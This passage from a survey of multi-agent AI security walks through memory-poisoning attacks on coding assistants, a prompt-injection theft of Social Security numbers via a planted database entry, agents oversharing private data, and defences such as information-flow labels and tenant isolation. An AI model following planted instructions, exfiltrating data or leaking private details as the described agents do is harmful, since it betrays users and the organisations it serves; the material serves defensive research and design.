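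Poisoned documents succeeded in 48% of attempts against Paul and Nandy's retrieval agent, while none led Safin and colleagues' Validator to approve an unsafe task. The two tests used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so a developer can't tell from these numbers which result to expect in a third system.

### MemoryTrap

Researchers at Cisco found a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Claude Code keeps notes about the user's preferences and projects in files on the user's computer. The version that Cisco examined loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The model therefore treated the notes as rules from the user.

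Cisco showed that a malicious software package could rewrite the notes when the user approved what looked like a routine installation. The false notes then affected every project and survived a restart. In one demonstration, the poisoned assistant recommended storing a secret access key in a project's source code, with no security warning.

After Cisco reported the flaw, Anthropic changed Claude Code in version 2.1.50 so that user memories no longer enter the system prompt. A script can still write a false note, but the note now carries less authority. Anthropic told Cisco that it fully trusts the machine's user, including any script that runs as that user, and that users are responsible for vetting the packages they install. Under that rule, signing the notes might not have helped, because a script running as the user could perhaps sign them too.

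A Cisco researcher who worked on the discovery calls it MemoryTrap in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, an article for the software security foundation OWASP. The researcher considers Anthropic's change the right fix "for the path we found" and asks how many other tools trust their stored notes the same way.

In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler of Cisco warns that one poisoned memory can reach other users and sub-agents. Cisco's own account demonstrates spread across projects and sessions, but not between users. Habler also says that companies often assume a memory is accurate because it is permanent.

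### How a bad entry persists and spreads

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how long a bad entry lasts by planting one malicious instruction in the first of a series of tasks. It tracked the instruction through five memory systems, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Four of the systems stored the instruction in some form at least 97% of the time. The fifth, Mem0, stored it 61% of the time, perhaps because it saves extracted facts and drops the rest.

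Depending on the memory system, the agent retrieved poison in 33% to 90% of later tasks and did what the attacker wanted in 8% to 21%. The poison had also spread to other entries, which supplied at least some of it in 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved any. This can happen when an agent acts on a poisoned entry and saves a record of what it did, which then supports the same behaviour next time.

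These tests used one agent at a time. With several agents, an entry can also move from one agent's private notes into the shared memory. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) screened entries at four points: when an agent writes them, when an agent retrieves them, when they move into shared memory and when another agent reuses them. In one set of tests, this defence succeeded 88.4% of the time, compared with 65.0% when it screened entries only at retrieval. But the system adjusted its trust in each entry by checking the agents' answers against the benchmark's correct ones, and a travel assistant has no correct answers to check against.

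### Finding everything that came from a bad entry

If the user discovers that the note about the hotel was wrong and deletes it, the shortlist, a summary of the trip and a saved preference for that hotel chain may all remain. *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, points out that the text of an entry doesn't show whether one of its sources has since been withdrawn. A clean-up program needs a record of which entries were derived from which others.

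Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or replaced a source in six existing memory systems and found that 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use. Their method follows the provenance links from the bad source and withdraws every item they lead to before trying to rebuild any of them. When the links were complete, no affected item stayed in use.

When they removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items escaped. One missing link can hide everything further down the chain. The result is about what one would expect if a typical item could be found only through 19 unbroken links:

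1 − 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.17.

With 5% of the links missing, the same formula gives 62%, and Zhao and colleagues measured 61.8%.

Even when the search is complete, much of what it withdraws can't be rebuilt without the bad source. Zhao and colleagues returned only 5% to 45% of the repairable items to use, depending on the data and the type of change.

Agents also destroy good memories when they clean up poisoned ones themselves. In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of model, memory system and harness. In one case, an agent saves a payment instruction valid until 30 June without its end date, and later follows it as a permanent rule. On average, malicious content persisted in 84.2% of cases. When asked to repair their memories, the agents removed or neutralised it in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they did so while keeping everything they needed in only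 56.1%.

The best and worst repair rates, 93.3% and 21.2%, both came from the A-MEM memory system with different models and harnesses, so the choice of memory system alone doesn't determine the repair rate.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tried to repair an agent's answer as well as its memory. Their method deletes the faulty entries, traces what depended on them, keeps anything that has separate support and reruns only the steps that affect the final answer. It produced a correct answer in 85.3% of 150 cases. But when they asked the same question again using the repaired memory, 26.6% of the corrected cases failed. Rerunning nearly every step cut this to 7.1%, but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six.

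Someone has to identify the faulty entries before this method can start. The main test also provides little evidence about removing derived memories. The method flagged 143 as possibly affected, but 141 of those had other support, and it withdrew none. Wang and colleagues accept a single unaffected source as sufficient support, even if it backs only part of a claim.

It may be better to keep doubtful entries from other agents from the start. In *MemTX* (2026), by Li, Wang and colleagues, a new entry stays tentative, and normally invisible to other agents, until it passes four checks. The checks cover its evidence, whether it is still current, whether it conflicts with existing entries and whether any of its sources is being withdrawn. The system also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while relevant entries are still tentative. In 24 simulated refund cases, no wrong refund went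 through with any of the five models tested.

If an accepted entry later proves wrong, MemTX withdraws the beliefs that came from it and sets summaries aside for rebuilding. This also depends on complete provenance. In one group of tests, agents copied private information into a shared summary without recording its source. MemTX and all eight alternatives failed every case because they had no link to follow.

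Automatic tools can't repair some poisoned memories even when they can find them. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard format for memory operations, reports tests in which a bad instruction sat inside an otherwise useful entry from a trusted source. No automatic method short of wiping the store could remove the instruction, so the standard's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. According to *MemAudit* (2026), once a store contains enough poisoned entries, they support one another and stop looking unusual, so deleting a few has little effect. Restoring an earlier copy of the whole memory may then be safer, although this also loses every good entry written since.

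None of these repairs can recover a payment that has already reached the wrong hotel. MemTX records the payment as an irreversible effect, and the user has to ask the hotel for a refund.

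## OMNI-LEAK and AgentLeak: private data passing between agents

The messages and notes that spread false beliefs also carry private information that some agents should not see, such as the Lisbon traveller's dialysis. Two benchmarks from February 2026 measure how such data leaks. OMNI-LEAK tests whether an outsider can steal records from a protected database, and AgentLeak counts the private details that agents share unnecessarily, mostly with one another.

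### Stealing from a protected database

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a small personnel system with three agents. An orchestrator takes questions from employees, a database agent looks up the answers and a notification agent sends emails. The database has a public table of departments and a private table of Social Security numbers. The database agent's access depends on who is asking. When an ordinary employee asks, the agent can't open the private table or even see that it exists, so that employee can't persuade it to reveal the numbers.

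The attacker in this test has no access to the private table but can add text to the public one. In a real company, she might do this by submitting a customer complaint that the company files automatically. She plants an instruction in the public table. Later, a manager with full access asks a harmless question about departments, and the database agent, using the manager's access, reads the planted text. If it follows the instruction, it fetches the private numbers and sends the orchestrator a request to forward them. The orchestrator then has the notification agent email them to the attacker.

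The access controls worked as designed. The manager was allowed to read the private table, and the notification agent was allowed to send email. The controls limited who could read the data but not where it could go afterwards.

This is the confused deputy problem spread over three agents. Lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading would have stopped the theft. It would also have been inconvenient, because the database agent would have lost the manager's access whenever it read a public entry that an outsider might have written.

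Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks in four styles of persuasion. Each attack had one version for an attacker who knew the database's layout and another for an attacker who didn't. They combined these with five harmless questions and three database sizes (5, 20 and 100 rows per table), and ran every combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models.

An attack succeeded only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address. The main measure is the total number of runs divided by the number of successful ones, or roughly how many questions privileged users would ask for each theft. The ranges below cover the three database sizes:

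| Model | Questions per theft, layout known | Questions per theft, layout unknown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4–6 | 7–13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 500 on the smallest database, otherwise no thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | No thefts |

(The paper gives both 9 and 13 for GPT-4.1-mini on the largest database with the layout unknown.)

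Naik and colleagues estimate that even if only one in 500 questions led to a theft, a company of 100 people could lose its data within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day, and that every question comes from someone with full access and touches the planted text. On those assumptions, the chance of at least one theft in five days is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Few companies give everyone full access, so the real risk would usually build up more slowly.

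### What made the theft easier

The size of the database had no consistent effect. Hiding its layout helped somewhat, most clearly with GPT-4.1, but three of the five models still leaked.

The specialist agents' model seemed to matter more than the orchestrator's. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the specialists, the attack succeeded once every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1-mini had rephrased the planted instruction in its report, so the orchestrator did not detect it. With the models swapped, the attack failed completely in four of six settings and needed at least 84 questions in the other two. Putting cheap specialists under an expensive orchestrator would therefore be less secure than the reverse.

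Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on the attacker's goal. In a version of the test without a notification agent, the attacker tried to get the private numbers copied into the public table. When the attacker knew the layout, this worked about once every 9 to 12 questions. Naik and colleagues suspect that safety training had taught the model to recognise phishing, which often involves a strange email address.

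That version also shows the orchestrator's effect, because the researchers ran the database agent both with and without one. When the attacker didn't know the layout, GPT-4.1 leaked roughly three to five times as often with the orchestrator. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked about as often or less. Testing the database agent alone would therefore not have predicted how often the combined system would leak.

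The attacks left traces in the answers to harmless questions. On the largest database, GPT-4.1 answered 92.0% of these questions correctly without an attack, but only 61.6% when an attacker knew the layout. A manager might notice the odd answers, though perhaps only after the email had gone out. Naik and colleagues recommend screening text before it enters the database, monitoring every handover and alerting a person to suspicious activity, but they did not test these measures.

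### Oversharing inside the system

Agents also pass on private data when nobody is trying to steal it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that produced an appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent that only had to verify something. Anyone who checked only the confirmation would have found nothing wrong.

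AgentLeak has 1,000 scenarios, divided equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 private fields, such as a diagnosis or an account number, and the task requires only three of them. Two experts in each area judged which fields were necessary. Any other field counts as a leak if it appears in a monitored channel, even if it only passes between two agents in the same system.

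El Yagoubi and colleagues identify seven channels: the final answer, messages between agents, data sent to tools, data returned by tools, shared memory, logs and saved files. Their main test covers the final answer, messages and memory. They ran each scenario with a single agent and again with a coordinator and a worker, using five models. This produced 4,979 valid pairs of runs.

| Where private data leaked | Single agent | Two agents |
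|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Adding a second agent reduced leaks in the final answers, perhaps because the coordinator received more structured instructions. The overall leak rate still rose, partly because the comparison counts three channels for two agents and only one for a single agent. The comparison leaves out the single agent's tool calls and logs, so it doesn't prove that two agents are riskier overall.

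Every model leaked more in messages than in answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rates (28.1% of messages and 3.3% of answers), and Mistral Large had the highest (96.2% and 47.5%). GPT-4o had the widest gap, with leaks in 76.8% of messages and 17.2% of answers.

Attacks made little difference to how often the messages leaked private data, which happened in 69.3% of runs without an attacker and 66.3% with the strongest kind of attacker. The agents shared the data without being prompted to by an attacker, probably because the easiest way to delegate a task is to pass on everything known about it. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a study of agents that carry out multi-step tasks, likewise reports that most leaks happen when an agent completes its task but tells the recipient too much.

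Leaks through tool calls may be more serious than leaks through messages, because tool calls can carry data out of the system. In a smaller test with 100 scenarios per model, agents sent unnecessary private data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios. In the Lisbon trip, an agent might type the user's medical history into the hotel's booking form.

### Why checking only the answer misses most leaks

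In 2,076 of the 4,979 two-agent runs (41.7%), the final answer contained no private data but a message or the memory did. Private data leaked somewhere in 68.9% of runs, so checking only the final answer misses about 61% of the runs that leaked (41.7 / 68.9). The paper's abstract says that this check misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs, including those with no leak.

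Filtering the answer can therefore make a system look much safer than it is. In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied filters to the recorded AgentLeak runs. Filtering only the answers reduced leaks in them from 27.2% to 2.9%, but the share of runs with a leak in the answer, messages or memory barely changed, from 68.9% to 68.8%. When they filtered all three, that share fell to 5.7%.

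Editing recordings can't show whether the agents would still have finished their work without the missing data. El Yagoubi and colleagues tested this in 120 live scenarios with a program that removed unnecessary fields from messages and memory. Internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The drop in completed tasks was modest, but the program had advance information about which fields each task needed. A developer would have to work out those fields for every kind of task.

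A filter must also recognise private information that an agent has reworded. El Yagoubi and colleagues count 184 leaks in which a model had paraphrased the data, compared with 42 that simpler checks for exact markers and standard formats could find. According to *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), which builds on their list of channels, paraphrase is common because a delegating agent restates the task in its own words. For example, a filter that looks for diagnosis codes would miss a note saying that a guest must be near a dialysis clinic.

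### Permitted facts that identify a person

Even a perfect check of every message can miss compositional leakage, in which several permitted facts together reveal a private one. Suppose a health agent may report medical needs without names, and a calendar agent may report absences without reasons. The health agent tells the organisers of a 40-person conference that one attendee has dialysis on Tuesday afternoon. The calendar agent tells them that only Maria will be away that afternoon, so they can infer that she is the attendee having dialysis.

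From the first fact alone, the patient could be any of the 40 attendees, but the two facts together point to Maria, even though neither agent broke its rule. If three people were away, each would have about a one-in-three chance of being the patient, which is still far more than the organisers should know.

Whether an answer is safe depends on what the attacker already knows, as in the customer-records experiment by Patil and colleagues. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that controls on individual steps address this kind of leak less than any other.

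Besides the shared veto described earlier, Patil and colleagues tested a defence in which each agent tries to guess what the questioner wants. It blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive queries but let only 53% to 62% of harmless inferences succeed, fewer than the veto did. The veto also creates a privacy risk, because the pooled query histories are another shared record to protect.

### Results on newer models

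Newer models have overtaken all ten that the two benchmarks tested. In October 2026, Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-Guard*, ran versions of both benchmarks on three more recent models, with and without a protective system that they had built at Oracle. Lower is better:

| Model | Oversharing test, unprotected | Oversharing test, protected | Database theft, unprotected | Database theft, protected |
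|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 23.1% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 24.9% | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Grok-4.3 | 42.8% | 17.0% | 16.3% | 0.1% |

These figures are not directly comparable with the original ones. The oversharing test used only scenarios with an attacker, and it covered answers, messages and tool calls but not memory. No code was available for the database theft, so Kachuee and colleagues rebuilt the system and wrote new attacks. They also scored how much data was exposed instead of counting complete thefts.

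Even so, two of the three models almost never exposed the database, while all three overshared. The oversharing rates may also understate the risk, because an agent that gets stuck early has less chance to leak anything. Without protection, Muse-Glimmer-30B completed only 18.0% of the harmless tasks in the oversharing test, and Grok-4.3 only 25.1%.

The protective system inspects what each agent reads and does, and compares messages with a written description of each agent's role. With GPT-5.6-Terra, the checks inside individual agents reduced oversharing from 23.1% to 10.2%, and adding the message comparison reduced it to 4.4%. In one case, the checks inside an agent allowed a draft letter containing a Social Security number, but the message check blocked it.

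For this benchmark, the descriptions listed the permitted and forbidden fields for each task, so the results show how well the system enforces a complete policy, which a developer would first have to write. Kachuee and colleagues also tested FIDES, which uses information-flow control. It eliminated oversharing with all three models but completed fewer harmless tasks across their six benchmarks.

### Laboratory defaults and real products

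These benchmarks may well overstate the danger. The notification agent in OMNI-LEAK could email any address without approval. Limiting it to staff addresses would have stopped the theft by email, but not the version in which the data went into the public table. AgentLeak used invented records and frameworks that don't filter internal messages by default.

AgentLeak also acknowledges that oversharing between trusted agents is not always a breach. It distinguishes between unnecessary sharing, the added risk this creates, and data actually reaching someone unauthorised. The benchmark mostly measures unnecessary sharing. If one company runs both agents and protects their logs, the data may never reach an outsider. But a medical record copied into six messages is harder to protect than one kept in a single place, and privacy laws such as Europe's GDPR require organisations to limit internal use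 too.

The 68.8% figure for messages is also a poor guide to other systems. In a smaller test of four popular frameworks, without attackers, 28% to 35% of runs leaked in messages. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the attacks in their main test, but 69.3% of the runs without attacks in that test also leaked. Differences in the tasks or set-up seem more likely to explain it. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of privacy in conversations between agents, criticises existing multi-agent benchmarks for not separating the effects of the dialogue, the model's ability, its reasoning mode and the agent's role.

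Laboratory tests can also understate the risk. Yang and colleagues note that many tests keep the agents, connections and permissions fixed throughout a run, while a deployed system may start new agents and reroute messages as it works. Each of these changes can expose private data to another recipient.

Tests on real products suggest that permissive laboratory frameworks only partly explain the leaks. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports that Claude Code running Claude Opus 5 completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks but leaked private data 32.5% of the time, rising to 46.0% over repeated runs. The same model leaked 43.6% of the time in OpenClaw, so the harness matters as well as the model. GPT-6 Astra leaked 45.0% of the time in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The study compares whole products, not single agents with teams, so it doesn't show how much delegation adds to the leak rate.

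Hidden instructions also work against real products. In a set of legal tasks in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), they succeeded 58.1% of the time against GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's toolkit, but only 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. One of the most effective attacks redirected confidential emails to the wrong person, as the last step of the database theft does. This attack succeeded up to 88.2% of the time against GPT-5.2.

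Both studies used real products on test tasks, so a company can't learn from their rates how often its own agents leak. To find out, it would have to inspect its agents' messages and tool calls as well as their answers. It would also have to store those records carefully, because they would contain the same private data.

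## Keeping data apart when agents share a service

Filters on agents' messages are meant to hold back private data that an agent already has. It is safer if the agent never receives the data, but this is harder to arrange when many customers share one service. Suppose the company behind the Lisbon traveller's assistant keeps every customer's notes in one searchable store. When another customer asks for a hotel near a dialysis clinic, the search may return the first traveller's notes as the best match, because it ranks documents by relevance regardless of whose they are.

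Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, tested a defence against this problem on OGX, an open-source server for running agents. They use "tenant" to mean a customer or department whose data must stay separate. A service could give every tenant its own copy of each model, but ten tenants using three models would then need 30 model servers instead of three.

### Three layers of separation

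When a document enters the store, the server tags it with its owner's attributes, such as team or project. It splits documents into short passages for searching, and every passage inherits its document's tag.

When an agent searches, the server first checks whether the user may search that collection. It then removes any passage whose tag doesn't match the user's attributes. This is attribute-based access control. OGX denies access unless a rule permits it.

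The third layer is the language model, which all tenants share. Sharing it is safe only if each prompt contains nothing that the user isn't allowed to see. The server therefore stores each tenant's conversations separately and checks permissions again at every turn. Arceo and Narsing assume that a model may repeat anything in its prompt, so they don't rely on it to withhold confidential data. The layers can't stop a model from repeating something it learned in training.

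These checks all run on the server, because a program on the customer's side could skip them. A tampered program, or an agent that has read a planted instruction, might call an unfiltered search or alter a request to a tool. If the server runs the searches and tools itself, the customer's program controls what it requests but not how the server carries out the request.

### The leakage test

Arceo and Narsing created three tenants (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. In 300 probes, a member of one department asked for another department's documents. Another 90 probes added a prompt injection, such as an instruction to ignore the access rules.

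| Where the agent's loop ran | Attribute checks | Ordinary probes that leaked | Injection probes that leaked | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's side | Off | 98–100% | 80.0% | 4.2 s |
| Customer's side | On | 0% | 0% | 3.9 s |
| Server | Off | 98–100% | 62.2% | 7.6 s |
| Server | On | 0% | 0% | 6.9 s |

The injections don't seem to have helped the attacker. Without the checks, ordinary search returned the other department's documents anyway, and the extra text may have made the queries match those documents less closely.

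A filter that deletes every passage with the wrong tag should score 0%, so the test mainly confirms that the filter works as designed. The filter still depends on correct tags and logins. If someone uploads a finance file under engineering's name, engineers can read it. The design also doesn't protect against an insider who controls the server.

Moving the loop to the server made no difference to leaks once the checks were on. Moving it matters when the customer's program is written to skip the checks, because the system is then in the condition shown in the first row of the table.

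The checks added about 19 milliseconds to a search, most of it spent confirming the user's identity. Running the loop on the server added about three seconds to each response and roughly halved the number of requests the system could handle under heavy load.

Filtering can also make a search miss relevant passages. Some databases find a fixed number of best matches first and apply the filter afterwards, which may leave nothing if most of the matches belong to other tenants. Such a search found all the relevant passages in its top five results when the store held 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them when it held 50,000. Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that apply the filter during the search, which avoids this loss.

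A company that doesn't want to rely on one filter to keep all tenants' data apart can have them share fewer parts of the system. *OGX* (2026), a description of the software, includes a hybrid set-up in which tenants share the models but each has a separate path to its own data.

These controls limit what a user may read but not where the data goes afterwards, so they would not have stopped the email theft in OMNI-LEAK.

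### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and to everything derived from it. Dorothy Denning set out the standard model in 1976. Its labels form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a join. The join, written ⊔, is the least strict label at least as strict as both.

Suppose an agent reads a company's public web page and its confidential salary file, then writes a summary of the two. The summary takes the stricter label:

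label(summary) = public ⊔ confidential = confidential.

If the email tool can send only public data to outside addresses, the system blocks it from sending them the summary. This happens even if the summary never mentions pay, because the system can't trace which words the model took from which source.

Labels can also list the people who may read something. If Ana and Ben may read a salary file, and Ben and Carla may read a legal file, only Ben may read a summary of both. Neither file is stricter than the other, so a ranking from public to secret can't express this.

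Other labels record whether data is trusted. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data is labelled untrusted, so an agent that has read a stranger's web page can lose the right to make payments. Software can use these labels to enforce Willison and Bista's rule about lowering a model's privileges.

A year after Denning's model, *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow* described how a compiler could prove, before a program ran, that its public results did not depend on confidential input. A compiler can follow each value through ordinary code, but nobody can yet do this reliably inside a language model. Agent systems therefore usually treat everything a model writes as dependent on everything it has read.

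### Why ordinary filters miss derived data

Derived data can reveal the original values even when it contains none of them. Suppose a report gives the average salary of a two-person team as €60,000, and the two people earn €50,000 and €70,000. A filter that searches the report for either salary would find nothing, but each person can work out the other's pay by doubling the average and subtracting their own.

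DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, proposed a remedy called data flow control in June 2026, arguing that existing tools are too limited. An access rule can block the salary file completely, but it can't allow averages over large groups while forbidding them over small ones. A filter on tool calls checks a request before the database runs it, so it generally can't determine which records will contribute to the answer. A filter on outputs checks the answer without any information about how it was produced.

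Under data flow control, a policy sets a condition on the records that contribute to each result, such as requiring a published average to draw on at least three people. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) also describes policies that keep one customer's records out of another customer's answers, or that forbid combining two tables unless a consent record exists. A simple "confidential" label can't express these conditions.

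The software rewrites each query so that the database checks the condition while the query runs. If a result breaks the policy, the database drops the offending rows or stops the query. The check adds very little time. In DAPLab's example, it added 0.11 milliseconds to a 100-millisecond query.

DAPLab also tested language models as checkers. It gave two frontier models a tax rule, a query and the query's results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Half of the queries did. The best accuracy was 50%, which GPT-5.5 achieved by rejecting every query. This was a small test of one rule, but it gives little reason to replace the database check with a model.

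The June version covers one query at a time, so an agent could copy records into an intermediate table with one query and misuse them with the next. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's prompts, tool calls and results as database tables, so that policies can also cover what the agent sends to a tool. On AgentLeak scenarios, this reduced leaks by an average of 66.9 percentage points across five models. The researchers did not measure how many of those tasks the agents still completed. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of the policies, with a separate set for each task, and researchers checked them.

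### CaMeL and FIDES

Two systems from 2025 applied labels within single agents. Both build on Willison's proposal to divide the work between a model that plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text and a second model that reads the text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, the planning model turns the user's request into a program before any tool runs. Before each tool call, the system checks where the data came from (*Operationalizing CaMeL*, 2025). A hotel listing can supply an address but can't add a payment to the plan. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the drawback is that the plan can't depend on what the tools return. For example, an agent asked to do everything on a to-do list can't plan the tasks without reading the list.

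*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, which is designed to handle more of these cases. FIDES is the system that eliminated oversharing in Kachuee and colleagues' tests. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the planner's own, FIDES stores the data under a name and shows the planner only that name. The planner can then pass an email to another tool without reading it.

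If the planner needs information from the email, it can send the second model a query that allows only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. A single answer of this kind can carry very little of a secret or an attacker's instructions. The planner can also read the email directly, but the planner's label then becomes stricter and it may lose access to some tools.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, none succeeded. These counts leave out cases the benchmark had misjudged. Hiding the text prevented most attacks, but only the policy checks stopped the planner from opening a malicious email and acting on it.

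FIDES can still leak information through an agent's choices. If an agent emails a clinic only when the user's file mentions dialysis, anyone who sees that the email was sent learns something about the file, even if the email quotes none of it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after an agent had read something private.

### Labels across several agents

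When agents delegate, the labels have to stay attached to data each time one agent passes it to another. For example, one agent might fetch a password, a second might reword the message that contains it, and a third might email the result.

*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attaches labels to the user's request and copies them along with every message between agents. The system holds back irreversible actions, such as sending an email, until it has checked the whole path that led to them. Across four benchmarks, this cut the average attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell by about four or five percentage points, to around 90%.

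SafeFlow doesn't offer the same guarantee as FIDES, because a language model assigns each request's labels. When Dai and colleagues disguised harmful requests with a known jailbreak method, 32.3% of the attacks succeeded.

Labels also need to outlast a single task, or an agent could lose them by saving a file and reopening it the next day. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line tool for agents, stores the labels with the files. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels between user requests. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels to give sub-agents more freedom, letting a sub-agent that has read untrusted text keep using tools as long as the labels permit each call. DelegateGuard, a system for limiting delegated authority, also uses labels.

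Labels protect data only within the system that enforces them. *Agent libOS* (2026), another design that uses labels, does not claim to control what a recipient does with data after delivery. If the booking agent tells the hotel's agent about the dialysis, the user's system can't stop the hotel from passing that information on.

*Data Governance in the World of Agents* (Mangtani, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta gives summaries and other derived data the same protection as their source and sends all results through one controlled exit. The paper still lists combining policies when agents delegate to one another as an unsolved problem.

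### When labels stop useful work

The main objection to information-flow control is that labels spread until useful work stops, a problem known as label creep. An orchestrator that reads one confidential file is itself labelled confidential, and so is every sub-agent it writes to afterwards. Eventually, every agent in the group may be barred from emailing a hotel, even about the check-in time.

Costa and colleagues' results show how much this can cost. The table gives the share of AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

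| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Adding labels to an ordinary agent stopped it from completing more than half of its banking tasks and most of its chat tasks. FIDES completed some of these but did worse on travel tasks, where the policies rarely blocked the agent's actions and GPT-4o struggled to work with hidden data. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68%. Some of the remaining failures are intended, because many banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids when the file is untrusted.

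A central orchestrator makes label creep worse because it picks up the label of everything it forwards. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated five agents sharing tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive. When all messages passed through an orchestrator, the share of calls under a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher than when the agents could contact each other directly.

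Direct links reduce the spread but give the company more to monitor. Five agents have 10 possible links between them, while 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents, such as one that handles all the banking, also helped, but no arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation used no language models, so it shows how far labels spread but not how many real tasks would fail.

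One reply is trusted declassification, in which a component the developers trust relaxes a label under set conditions. A program might remove the names and amounts from the salary summary, then mark it public. In Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues' *APPA* (2026), an agent can send a temporary copy of itself to read an untrusted page. The copy can return only a value from a fixed list, and the original agent keeps its old label. Agents using APPA completed 64.2% to 91% of their tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a deceived copy can still pick a false value from the list, such as "available" for a hotel that is full.

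When protected data is declassified, its security depends on whatever approves the release. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) uses a content checker that returns only "safe" or "blocked", so that it can't reveal the protected data in an explanation. The data still leaks if the checker wrongly returns "safe".

Finer labels would avoid some unnecessary blocks. A system can label each field of an email separately, marking the date as trusted but not the text. Costa and colleagues also discuss a method that estimates which inputs influenced an answer, then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. If the summary drew only on the public web page, the agent could then email it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats how finely to label data as an open question, because a model reads text from many sources as a single stream.

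Agents also complete more tasks if the system explains why it blocked them. Summers and colleagues compared three responses to a policy violation on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo. All three kept attack success at about 0%. Compared with having no defence, ending the task at the first violation lowered the completion rate by 36.2 percentage points, and a generic warning lowered it by 10.5. A message that named the broken rule and pointed to permitted data raised it by 6.5 points, to 61%. The defence relied partly on a language model to spot planted instructions, because some AgentDyn documents mix them with information the agent needs.

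The remaining option is to ask a person. Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planner about the policies and lets it ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted data. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each action separately. With the model o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of the tasks, slightly fewer than FIDES's 75.7%.

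Prudentia doesn't let users declassify private data in the same way. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the decision to release a secret depends on the situation, so the user should judge each message. Their results also assume that the user always decides correctly. People who see many approval requests may start approving them without reading them. Someone who approves the salary summary also needs to know that the salary file went into it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing the labels and the origin of the data in the request itself, but they have not yet designed or tested a screen that does this.

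## Attacks that borrow a more privileged agent's authority

Information-flow control limits where data can go, but an attacker may want an action instead of data, such as a payment that only the Lisbon traveller's booking agent can make. The attacker can trigger that action through control-flow hijacking, which changes the order in which a system calls its agents and tools (its control flow) so that a privileged agent does something the user never requested.

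### From a web page to an agent that runs code

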